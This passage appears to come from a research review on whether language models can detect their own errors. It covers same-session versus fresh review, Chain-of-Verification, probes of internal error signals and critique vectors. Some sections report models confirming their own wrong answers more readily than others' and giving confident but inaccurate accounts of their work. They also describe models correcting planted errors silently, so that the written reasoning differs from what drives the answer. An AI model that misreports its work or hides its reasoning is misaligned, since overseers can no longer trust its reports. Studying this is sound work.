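Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed them under four conditions. Song scored the reviews by precision (the share of reported problems that were planted errors), recall (the share of planted errors found) and F1, which combines the two:

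F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Review | Precision | Recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single same-session review. The first version of Song's paper claimed an advantage over all the alternatives. The revised version withdraws that broader claim and excludes a set of results whose records Song could not verify. The same-session reviews were also in Korean and the new-session reviews in English, which complicates the comparison.

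The study therefore gives no evidence that losing the earlier conversation makes a review worse. But the errors were planted, so the model's earlier activations would have held no information about how they arose. A fair test of whether a model can access its earlier computation needs errors that the model made itself.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code they had written themselves. The ratings separated working from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new context, but only 0.89 to 0.92 in the conversation that had produced the code. So the models judged their code less well when they had the most information about how it was written. Access to earlier activations might have helped a little, but any benefit was smaller than the harm from reviewing in the same conversation.

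### Models marking their own proofs

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, also studied mistakes that models had made themselves, in proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts marked all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58 percent of the steps were right.

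The models then marked the proofs too. On most problems, the share of its own steps that a model marked correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking a proof is easier than writing one. The comparison sets a low bar, however, because a model that approved every step would get the same score for marking as for writing. The difference between the two scores comes to:

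marking score − writing score = (wrong steps rejected − right steps rejected) ÷ all steps

A positive difference means only that the model rejected more wrong steps than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 approved most steps, regardless of who wrote them, even though only four of its own 72 solutions were entirely correct.

Each model also marked the other models' proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no visible advantage in finding errors in proofs it had written. It caught errors less reliably in its own proofs than in those of the other two models. Gemini may have been missing its own mistakes because they were its own, or its errors may have been harder to spot, since GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs. Gemini approved 93 percent of the correct steps in its own proofs and 85 percent of those in GPT-5's, perhaps because it was more lenient towards its own work or found its own style of argument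 easier to follow.

All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may grade proofs much better. Better grading alone would not show that they had gained access to their own computation, because better mathematical ability also helps a model find errors in other models' proofs.

### Explaining an error after seeing the right answer

People also ask a model to explain a mistake after telling it the right answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) examined such explanations from six models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. Lee chose answers that go against expectations. The teenager wrote formally, and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets.

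DeepSeek V4 matched 23 percent of the answers correctly when it had no information about where they came from, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence was 88 percent. Lee later revealed the right matches and asked the model why it had made its choices. It used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of 114 explanations. Lee concludes that a model's skill at diagnosing its errors does not correspond to the quality of its judgement.

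DeepSeek also had more errors to explain than the most accurate models, so it had more chances to mention stereotypes. Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o are a better comparison because they did nearly as badly, with 35 and 25 percent correct. They used such words in only 5 of 113 and 2 of 114 explanations. All three most often gave the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old, so the difference probably lies in how they describe their mistakes rather than in the mistakes themselves. DeepSeek also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, which suggests a learned form of apology.

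The study is small, with three texts on one topic in one language and no human guesses for comparison. Lee counted words automatically, and the count doesn't separate uses that attribute a mistake to the model's own stereotyping from other uses of the word. The results can't show how often models misjudge writers or how often their explanations of mistakes are wrong.

DeepSeek's explanation may be true, but it gave that explanation after seeing the texts, its own guesses and the right matches. An outside reader with the same information could have suggested stereotyping too, just as any observer might have offered the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson's subjects gave. In some sessions, DeepSeek said it had associated enthusiasm for sport with adolescence. Lee could test this by removing the hockey from the 45-year-old's answer. If the association caused the error, the model should then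 be less likely to attribute the answer to the teenager.

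## Checking answers by a fixed procedure

A model that criticises its own answer freely also chooses what to examine, and it may pass over the very points it got wrong. Structured verification fixes the steps in advance. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced the best-known version, in which one model carries out four steps without a search engine or other tools:

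1. Draft: the model answers the user's question.
2. Plan: it reads the question and the draft, and writes check questions about the draft's factual claims.
3. Answer: it answers the check questions.
4. Revise: it reads the draft together with the check questions and their answers, and writes a corrected answer.

In the researchers' example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and ChatGPT's draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then answers check questions about where each was born, giving Chicago, Queens (a part of New York City) and Boston, so the revised list keeps only Trump. The model received no new facts during the check, and it had listed Clinton even though it could say where she was born.

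### Why the draft should be out of sight

If the draft is still in the prompt during the third step, the model tends to repeat the draft's claims. Even a single wrong claim in a question can have this effect. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked ChatGPT when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, and it answered 29 July 1957, but it said yes when they asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957.

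They therefore compared several versions of the procedure, using Llama 65B, a Meta model from 2023. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the check questions in one prompt that includes the draft. In the two-step version, it answers them in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt. For biographies, the researchers also tried adding a step in which the model compares each answer with the draft and marks whether the two agree.

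| Version | Birthplace lists, share correct | Wikipedia category lists, share correct | Short factual answers, F1 | Biographies, factual accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factored, with comparison step | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

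Hiding the draft helped on every task. Separating the questions made no consistent difference. With only about 55 questions in each list test, the gap between 36 and 32 percent may be due to chance. On the category lists, the factored version reached 22 percent with open questions but 19 percent with yes-or-no questions, which repeat the draft's claim in the prompt.

The procedure improves answers mostly by deleting claims. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version removed about three quarters of the wrong names, cutting the average from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also removed about a third of the right ones, cutting that average from 0.59 to 0.38. Random deletion would have left the share of correct names at 17 percent, so the checks were better than chance at separating right names from wrong ones. The deletions were more selective in biographies. With the comparison step, the scores and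 lengths imply that wrong facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while correct ones fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

The revision prompt for biographies presents the draft as a passage of context and the check answers as information "from another source", although the model wrote both. This wording may explain some of the gain, since Chen and colleagues found that models point out an error more often when a label attributes it to something outside their own reasoning.

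### What a contradiction can show

Only about 17 percent of the names in Llama's birthplace lists were correct, but the model answered about 70 percent of the check questions about individual names correctly. For the lists, the model had to name people given a city and a profession, while for the check questions it had to give a birthplace for a name. A person may likewise struggle to list composers born in Vienna but know at once where Schubert was born.

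A check question thus retrieves stored knowledge in another way. If its answer is right and contradicts the draft, the model had stored information that the draft failed to use. The contradiction doesn't show why the model wrote Clinton's name. The cause might have been her years as a senator for New York, or her fame. Someone who found the same error with an encyclopedia would know just as much about its cause.

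The results also provide no evidence that the model benefits from access to its earlier computation. In the two-step and factored versions, the model answers the check questions without seeing the draft or having access to the activations it computed while writing it. These versions did better than the joint one, in which the model could at least reread the draft.

### When the model does not know the answer

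A second way of retrieving stored knowledge helps only if the model has that knowledge. In the original tests, Chain-of-Verification scored higher overall than Perplexity AI's search-based system but did worse on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in specialised fields such as engineering, the procedure may confirm wrong answers without outside data.

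Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested this in chemistry and materials science. They ran the four steps 4,427 times with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, and counted errors among the answers that gave a definite value. With the procedure, the error rate for molecular formulas fell from 21.7 to 18.8 percent, and the rate for space groups, which describe a crystal's symmetry, went from 5.8 to 6.0 percent. The rate for formation energies, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, went from 31.3 to 29.5 percent. The 29.5 percent figure comes from a recheck, because the grading program had misread a typographic minus sign in about a quarter of the procedure's answers.

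Polat and colleagues conclude that the models could not supply a reference value they lacked. Their other results suggest that this explains the results for formulas better than those for formation energies. When they sampled eight answers to each question and selected one, the error rate for formation energies fell to 21 percent. They infer that models have often seen the right energy but produce it unreliably. If so, a check question yields another unreliable value, which may contradict the draft, and the model can't necessarily tell which is right.

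Another of their experiments shows that a contradiction by itself may be little help in identifying wrong answers. A program that looked up energies in a database caught 19 percent of the wrong ones. They added an alarm that went off when a model's repeated answers disagreed, which raised the share caught to about 94 percent. But the alarm also went off for 94 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's correct energies. It did not supply the correct value, and only 46 percent of the flagged answers were right after a second attempt. The overall error rate did not improve.

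### Whether more checks help

In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of check questions for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about images. The model answered a question, checked its answer, and tried again if the verdict was no. In the direct version, it judged the answer immediately, using one of five prompts. In the other version, it first wrote and answered one, two or three check questions.

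| Way of checking | Photographs | Science questions | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, range over five prompts | 47.2–52.4% | 81.6–82.2% | 55.0–57.0% |
| One check question | 51.7% | 81.4% | 53.7% |
| Two check questions | 50.6% | 80.9% | 52.1% |
| Three check questions | 50.2% | 80.6% | 51.4% |

Accuracy fell with each added check question on all three sets. Zhu and colleagues call the check questions less stable than direct prompts. They suggest that these questions carry over the model's original uncertainty, draw attention away from the user's question, and add errors of their own. On science questions and tables, every direct prompt scored higher than every version with check questions. But on photographs, the worst direct prompt scored lowest of all, so the wording of a direct prompt can matter more than whether the model writes check questions.

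*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) reports that a model improved more when it checked its own training solutions more thoroughly. Qwen3-4B wrote eight solutions to each of many mathematics problems, judged them itself, and then trained on those it accepted. With the simple verifier, the model judged five times whether a solution was correct. With the multi-stage verifier, it made three kinds of check, five times each, and accepted only solutions that passed them all. It guessed the problem from the solution and compared the guess with the original, looked for factual or logical errors, and judged whether the solution was correct. Training raised the model's average score on two new mathematics tests by 8.4 percentage points with the multi-stage verifier and 4.9 points with the simple one.

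Lee and Liang attribute the difference to the structure of the checks, but the multi-stage verifier also made four times as many calls to the model and set a stricter standard. Repeating the simple check to match the number of calls would help separate these explanations. The scores measure how useful the accepted solutions were for training, so they only indirectly reflect how many errors the verifier caught.

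The two studies are compatible, because a false alarm costs more in one setting than in the other. Suppose each check wrongly rejects a correct answer 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, and an answer must pass every check:

share of correct answers rejected = 1 − 0.95ᵏ, where k is the number of checks

The procedure rejects 14 percent of correct answers with three checks and 54 percent with 15. These rejections harm a user if the model then replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. They matter less when building a training set, because the rejected solution is simply left out and the model may have written other correct solutions to the same problem. Strict checking also keeps out most errors. If the checks are independent, a wrong solution that passes each one 70 percent of the time would pass all 15 less than 1 percent of the time.

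### Errors that no single check covers

A model can answer every check question correctly and still accept a false answer if the error is in how the answer combines the facts. Suppose a clinical report gives average pain scores that fell from 60 to 40 in older patients and from 70 to 45 in younger ones. The claim "the drug reduced pain, most of all in older patients" passes a check on whether pain fell and another on whether it fell in older patients. The claim is false because scores fell by 20 points in older patients and 25 in younger ones.

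Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, built about 200 claims of this type from each of three sources: clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. They kept the most prominent part of each claim true and made another part false, often one that a reader could test only by combining several pieces of evidence. All eight commercial models they tested rejected fewer of these claims than of ordinary false ones. With charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87 percent of the ordinary false claims and 61 percent of the new ones, while GPT-5.4 rejected 93 and 88 percent.

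Liu and colleagues describe salient-constraint checking, in which the model tests the most prominent condition and accepts the claim if that condition holds. To find out why models do this, they gave them some of the intermediate work. Listing the relevant facts separately did not consistently help, but explaining how the facts were related did. The models therefore seem to have more trouble combining facts than finding them.

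Telling a model to check every part of a claim is not enough to solve this. Gemini rejected more false claims, but also more true ones, when it was told to list the parts of a claim and accept it only if the evidence supported all of them. In effect, the instruction made the model stricter but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

They also ran a small test of self-checking with GPT-4o mini, an older model, on 200 mathematics problems and 200 science questions. They counted a rejection as valid only if the answer was wrong and the model identified the actual mistake. About 25% of its rejections were valid on both sets. Instructing the model to check every condition raised this only to 29% in mathematics and 27% in science. A fixed procedure can thus lead a model to reject a wrong answer for a reason unrelated to the error.

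### Checks that use outside evidence

Many newer procedures use documents or databases. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, had a model search for an answer four times and then choose among the results. To choose, the model splits the user's question into requirements, retrieves evidence on each requirement for each candidate answer, and marks the requirement as supported, contradicted or not found. It then picks the candidate with the largest share of supported requirements.

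Using detailed checks to choose among four candidate answers raised GPT-5 mini's average accuracy on four sets of search questions from 59.2 percent with one search to 67.4 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 71.3 to 76.9 percent. Most of the gain came from having four candidates. Choosing the one with the highest stated confidence already gave 65.8 and 75.5 percent, so the detailed checks added about 1.5 points.

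Wrong answers often pass many of the checks. In a sample of five wrong answers from each model, GPT-5 mini marked 26 of 60 requirements as supported by the evidence, and Gemini marked 67 of 83. A checker that stopped after the most prominent requirements would have accepted some of these answers.

Outside evidence helps most when the model doesn't know the answer. The database program that Polat and colleagues built looks up each value and, if the model's value is wrong, gives the model the right one and has it answer again. They express the resulting error rate as:

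new error = old error × (1 − caught × repaired) + (1 − old error) × false alarms × spoiled

Here "caught" is the share of wrong answers the program flags, and "repaired" is the share of those the model then corrects. "False alarms" is the share of right answers the program flags, and "spoiled" is the share of those the model then gets wrong. For molecular formulas, the old error was 22 percent, the program caught 82 percent of the errors, and the model repaired 97 percent of those. With few spoiled answers, the formula predicts an error rate of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5 percent. The observed rate was about 4 percent.

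*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks each claim against the guidelines and corrects the claims that fail. An audit found 284 hallucinated statements in the first answers. After correction, 32 answers, or 1.7 percent, still contained a genuine error.

These successes are weak evidence that a model has access to its own states, because the check compares an answer with a document or a database entry, which another model could also do. In the chemistry study, an ordinary program did the checking without a language model. FineVerify uses the same model to answer and to check, but the check doesn't require the record of the search that produced the answer.

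### The same questions, answered by another model

A fixed procedure that uses only the model's own knowledge adds information if the model can answer the check questions more reliably than the original one, the draft doesn't influence those answers, and the questions cover whatever is wrong. The checks must also make different errors from the draft. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that extra sampling can reduce random variation but leave a shared systematic error unchanged. If a model has wrongly learned that Bloomberg was born in New York, asking again in a new prompt will only confirm the draft.

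A different model could meet all these conditions when checking the same draft. To test for privileged access, researchers can therefore have two models, A and B, write drafts and answer the same check questions about both sets. For each pairing, they would measure how well the check answers separate right claims from wrong ones, for example by AUROC, and calculate:

self-advantage = (A checks A + B checks B) − (A checks B + B checks A)

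This comparison matters because a stronger checker does better whoever wrote the draft. In the study of image questions, larger outside models were generally better judges. The formula cancels differences in checking ability and in how easy each model's errors are to spot. A positive result would mean that the models check their own drafts better than expected from their general ability.

The closest existing experiments suggest the opposite. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a new context and without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the study found that all six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would then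 accept 70 to 90 percent of its own. *PROVE* (2026) likewise found that each of four models did worst at checking its own answers about medical images.

These results suggest that a model's checks share the faults of its answers, but they don't rule out privileged access. In *Verification Mirage*, the checker worked in a new context, without the activations from when it wrote the answer. A fuller test would also have the model check its answer within the original conversation, give the other model the same text, and see whether the model that wrote the answer gains more from it.

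Privileged access could also help in the planning step, if a model wrote its check questions about the claims it had been least sure of while writing. Researchers could test this by having the model that wrote a draft and another model each write only one question about it, then comparing how often each model's question concerns a real error. The original biography test could not have revealed this advantage, because the model was prompted to write a question about every fact.

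## Error signals inside the model compared with the critique it writes

A critique can miss a mistake because the model's activations contain no sign of it, or because they contain a sign that doesn't affect what the model writes. Comparing the critique with an answer key can't distinguish these cases, so some researchers have recorded or altered a model's activations while it judges its own work.

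### A verdict and a second attempt

Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B judge its own trivia answers with a Y or N and then answer again, with its first answer and verdict in view. Over 7,227 questions, accuracy rose from 75.5 percent on the first attempt to 79.2 percent on the second.

Gemma confirmed 98 percent of its right answers as correct, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. It then changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 percent of those it had confirmed. By these figures, it had confirmed about 330 of the 856 wrong answers it changed. About a third of the changes produced a right answer, whether Gemma had confirmed or rejected the original answer.

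The researchers argue that the gain required a separate evaluation of the answer, because under greedy decoding a model can't improve by drawing a better sample by chance. But some of the gain may come from a difference between the prompts. The first required a concise answer with no reasoning, while the last had no such limit, and the replies to it often contained reasoning. Asking the final question without a verdict before it would show how much of the gain came from allowing the model to reason.

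### Predicting the verdict and predicting the truth

Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the post-answer token, which the model computes before it reaches the instruction to verify. They compared the probes with the best prediction they could make from measures such as stated confidence, log-probabilities and, for later steps, the strength of the verdict. The table gives the AUROC of each.

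| What the researchers predicted | Best combination of other measures | Probe at the post-answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The paper also reports 0.892 for the verdict on wrong answers, apparently from a probe trained on all answers. Both figures are far above 0.715, so the verdict is largely determined before anyone asks the model for it.

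However, the verdict is often mistaken, and a probe that predicts it well also predicts when it is mistaken. Every answer in the second row of the table is wrong, so a perfect error detector would reject them all and couldn't predict which ones Gemma confirms. The 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdicts on its wrong answers, not how well Gemma detects its errors.

The verdicts themselves are a poor guide to the truth. Someone who knew only whether Gemma had written Y or N could separate right answers from wrong ones with this AUROC:

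(share of right answers confirmed + share of wrong answers rejected) ÷ 2 = (0.98 + 0.32) ÷ 2 = 0.65

Gemma's stated confidence did better on the same questions, at 0.74. The strength of the verdict, or how much more likely the model was to output Y than N, may carry more information than the letter alone. But the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with that strength and at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Kumaran's probes of Gemma 4 also tracked the model's decision more closely than they tracked correctness.

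Some evidence suggests that the model's internal state carries signs of doubt that its verdict omits. Among the wrong answers that Gemma had confirmed with a Y, the probe predicted which ones it would change anyway with an AUROC of 0.867, against 0.556 for the other measures. A user who saw only the Y would have had little warning of the change.

### Whether a revision will succeed

The most useful signal would predict which errors the model can fix. The probe had a small advantage over stated confidence and the strength of the verdict at this task. Given one revision that succeeded and one that failed, the probe would rank them correctly 61 percent of the time. Stated confidence and the strength of the verdict were close to guessing, at 52.4 and 53.1 percent. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 67.9 percent and the other measures 57.5 percent.

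Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model represents whether it has the knowledge to produce a better answer. General knowledge of the topic could also explain the result, so they estimated how reliably Gemma could retrieve each answer by sampling the model 20 times. The probe still improved predictions of second-attempt accuracy after they controlled for this estimate. But without the probe, the other measures in that analysis already had an AUROC of 0.915, so the analysis can't have been limited to the 856 changed answers, where the same kinds of measures did no better than chance. The control therefore doesn't settle what the 0.614 reflects.

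The probe did much better on wrong answers that Gemma had not written. GPT-4o supplied three false answers to each of 1,929 questions: a plausible one, an easy one to reject, and one from an unrelated subject. Gemma confirmed 31, 11 and 2 percent of these, respectively, compared with 59 percent of its own wrong answers to the same questions. When Gemma replaced a supplied answer, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 whether the replacement would be right. This task is different, though, because Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly to begin with, so predicting success largely means predicting whether it already knew the answer.

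The supplied answers also provide evidence about privileged access. The researchers presented them as "the candidate's answer", yet activations at the post-answer token predicted the verdict on them almost perfectly. A probe trained only on Gemma's own answers reached 0.84 on the easy supplied answers. The signal seems to reflect an evaluation of whatever answer is in the prompt, whoever wrote it. The same evaluation may explain Gemma's leniency towards its own mistakes, since the model usually evaluates the mistakes it produces as plausible. The change of label could also have contributed, as it did in Tsui's experiments on models' blind spot for their own errors.

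### Removing and restoring the signal

To test whether the signal affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues measured how well Gemma distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score called d′:

d′ = z(share of right answers confirmed) − z(share of wrong answers confirmed)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that confirms right and wrong answers equally often scores zero. On 1,000 questions, Gemma scored 1.17. Overwriting the answer's tokens cut this to 0.09, and restoring the post-answer token at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74 percent of the loss. Restoring the next token had no effect, although a probe could predict the verdict from that token too.

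The post-answer token can supply the information the verdict needs, but it was not necessary. Replacing its activations with an average left the score unchanged, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. At layer 27, the score was 0.31 when both tokens' activations were replaced, compared with 0.82 when only the last answer token's were.

In Qwen, overwriting the answer lowered d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83, so the model could still tell to a fair extent which answers had been wrong, even though it could no longer read them. The researchers attribute this to the question, which was left intact and contains clues to its difficulty. More than half of Qwen's apparent error detection may therefore have had little to do with the answer.

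### Probes for correctness in reasoning models

A one-letter verdict leaves out the long written reasoning that many current models produce. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the reasoning of six models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece contained an intermediate answer. They trained a small classifier to predict, from the activations at the end of each piece, whether its answer was right. The training labels came from an answer key rather than from the model's own verdicts.

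Probes on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probes could also make predictions before the model had finished working out the answer, though less accurately. A tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, their accuracy was 65 percent, compared with a peak of 79 percent.

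The probes transferred unevenly to new material. One trained on school mathematics scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. Probes trained on any of the easier sets ranked answers to difficult competition problems fairly well, at 0.69 to 0.81, but their calibration was poor, with an ECE of 0.25 to 0.31. The probabilities a probe gives are therefore unreliable on a different kind of problem.

Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop the model's reasoning once an answer seemed likely enough to be right. This cut token use by 24 percent, while accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. They infer that the model has information about correctness but fails to use it efficiently. The saving shows that much of the later checking was unnecessary. But they compared the probe only with stopping after a fixed number of answers. Someone reading only the model's output might have saved as many tokens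 by stopping it when it reached the same answer twice, which such models often do.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared a probe with the model's stated confidence in the same reasoning. On 200 mathematics problems, a probe of Qwen2.5-3B separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.953, while the AUROC for stated confidence was 0.674. The model's average confidence rating was 4.55 out of 5 for its wrong solutions, only slightly below the 4.87 for its right ones. For 65 percent of the wrong solutions, the probe predicted an error but the model's rating was at least 4.

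Much of the probe's success seems to come from recognising hard problems. When Yuan and colleagues compared several attempts at the same problem, the scores of right and wrong attempts differed by only 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores follow a normal curve. Some drop is expected because a model that succeeds only sometimes is working on borderline problems. But the probe was also little help in choosing among attempts. With 12 attempts per problem, at least one was right 88 percent of the time. Choosing the attempt with the best probe score gave 62 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for a random choice and 75 percent for the most common answer. A probe that could tell right attempts from wrong ones on the same problem would have come much closer to 88 percent.

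Yuan and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words of the first reasoning step. It reached 0.59, while a probe of the activations at that step reached 0.79. They call the difference a "concealment gap". But their classifier relied on word frequencies, so it couldn't follow a calculation. To find out whether the information was missing from the text, they would have to give the same step to a capable reader, such as another language model.

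Even knowing which solutions were wrong would not have helped this model much. Having it retry every problem lowered accuracy from 60 to 57 percent, and having it retry only the solutions that an answer key marked wrong raised accuracy by one point. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", partly because accuracy fell to zero when they blended in activations from a correct solution. That drop shows how disruptive the blending was, but it leaves open whether the model uses the error signal when it rates or revises its work.

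### Recovering from a planted error without mentioning it

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic mistake at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text added three and four to get six. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters kept this error throughout its reasoning and calculated that ten eggs were left to sell, for $20. In its final answer, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 without commenting on the change, found nine eggs left, and gave the correct $18.

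On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three R1 models recovered silently from planted errors in 55 to 78 percent of cases and corrected them openly in their reasoning in fewer than 6 percent. On the harder MATH500 problems, the rate of silent recovery was 41 to 59 percent. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly corrected 43 percent of the planted GSM8K errors and recovered silently from another 20 percent.

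Phan and colleagues attribute silent recovery to a "hidden critique ability" that detects the error without putting it into words. They tested two other explanations, one of which was that the models had memorised the answers, since GSM8K is public. When the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new numbers and settings, the R1 models still recovered silently in 69 to 72 percent of cases, which memorised answers can't explain.

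The models draw on their faulty reasoning when they recover, rather than ignoring it and solving the problem again from the question. The R1 models still recovered in 41 to 67 percent of GSM8K cases when the researchers hid the question, and in 32 to 63 percent when the researchers made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above".

But neither control rules out the simpler explanation that the model takes the original numbers from the reasoning and adds them again. With the question hidden, the reasoning still included the facts that the owner eats three eggs and bakes with four, and the model again wrote 3 + 4 = 7. It may never have detected that the earlier sum was wrong. This explanation also fits the rise in Qwen3-4B's rate of silent recovery, from 20 to 81 percent, when the researchers ended the reasoning immediately after the planted sum.

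To separate detection from recalculation, researchers could look for an error signal at the planted sum, before the final answer begins. If removing that signal left the model's recovery unchanged, recovery would not depend on it.

### What the critique vector represents

Phan and colleagues instead looked at activations during the final answer. For 1,000 questions, they paired a run containing a planted error with an ordinary run, using only pairs in which both final answers were right. They averaged the activations over the words of each final answer and calculated:

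critique vector = average of (activations with the planted error − activations without it)

The words that the vector makes more likely include "Wait", "wrongly", "Nope" and Chinese expressions for "but actually". Adding the vector to the activations made the models better at locating faulty steps in solutions written by others, by about 5 percentage points on one benchmark, and subtracting it made them worse. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50 percent.

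These opposite effects make it unlikely that steering simply disturbed the models, and show that the vector influences error detection. As a control, steering with the input embedding of the word "wrong" had small and inconsistent effects. On ordinary MATH500 problems, though, adding the critique vector changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. The vector may encourage a model to object and recheck, which is most useful when the experimenter has made sure there is an error to find.

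It is less clear what the vector represents without steering, because the two groups of runs differ both in whether the model recovered from an error and in whether the preceding text contained one. A classifier trained on the same contrast separated the groups almost perfectly, but it could have done so by recognising corrupted text.

Phan and colleagues tested whether the classifier reflects recovery by applying it to runs in which the planted error led to a wrong final answer. It placed 64 to 68 percent of these in the "recovered" group, compared with at least 98 percent of the runs that had recovered. They consider the first figure close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and infer that the classifier does reflect recovery. But the classifier had learned to tell corrupted runs from clean ones, and it put almost no clean runs in the "recovered" group, so the baseline for comparison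 should be nearer to zero than to 50 percent. Against that baseline, the rate for failed runs is high, which suggests that corrupted text accounts for a good part of the signal.

A classifier trained only on runs with planted errors told recovered runs apart from unrecovered ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. But its activations came from the final answer, where the text of the two groups differs. For example, a recovered answer gives 3 + 4 = 7, contradicting the reasoning above it, while an unrecovered answer repeats the mistake. The classifier might be detecting that contradiction in the text rather than a process that caused the recovery.

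Silent recovery was also rare when the models made their own mistakes. Without planted errors, the models reasoned wrongly but still gave the right answer on at most 1.9 percent of all problems, including those where the reasoning was right. R1-8B, the model with the highest rate, reasoned wrongly on 17.5 percent of GSM8K problems, so it recovered from about 11 percent of its own mistakes. It recovered silently in 55 percent of cases with planted errors.

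The planted mistakes were in sums that these models could easily do. A model's own mistakes often come from a misreading or a gap in its knowledge, and reworking the problem tends to reproduce them. Planted mistakes are therefore a poor guide to how many of its own mistakes a model detects but does not report.

### What a model does when it says it has checked

A written check can also imply more than the computation behind it supports. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) traced such a check in a 3-billion-parameter model they trained on a single number game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for instance 20, 14 and 40 to make 28. It tried combinations one at a time and labelled each "not 28" or "this works".

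Because the target appears in the prompt, the researchers looked for attention heads that attend to it whenever the model finds a solution. They found 33 among the model's 576 heads. Switching off just three of these disabled verification. The model then found correct combinations, labelled them as wrong and kept searching. Adding a vector from a probe could also make the model write that a combination worked when it did not.

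The three heads help compare the latest result with a number in the prompt, which is the right check for this game and one that any reader of the text could make. Lee and colleagues point out that many other tasks require a model to verify an answer against its general knowledge, and they don't claim to have found the whole mechanism even for this game. In a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, they had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads to disrupt this check. Even then, the model usually rejected the correct combination at first, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it.

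Comparing numbers works less well when the task is to check a calculation. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters could judge whether short solutions to addition problems were valid. One faulty solution contained the equation 5 + 8 = 16. Another had the correct sum, 13, but gave the final answer as 16 apples. The models' accuracy ranged from about 60 percent for a general model to 99 percent for one trained on mathematics.

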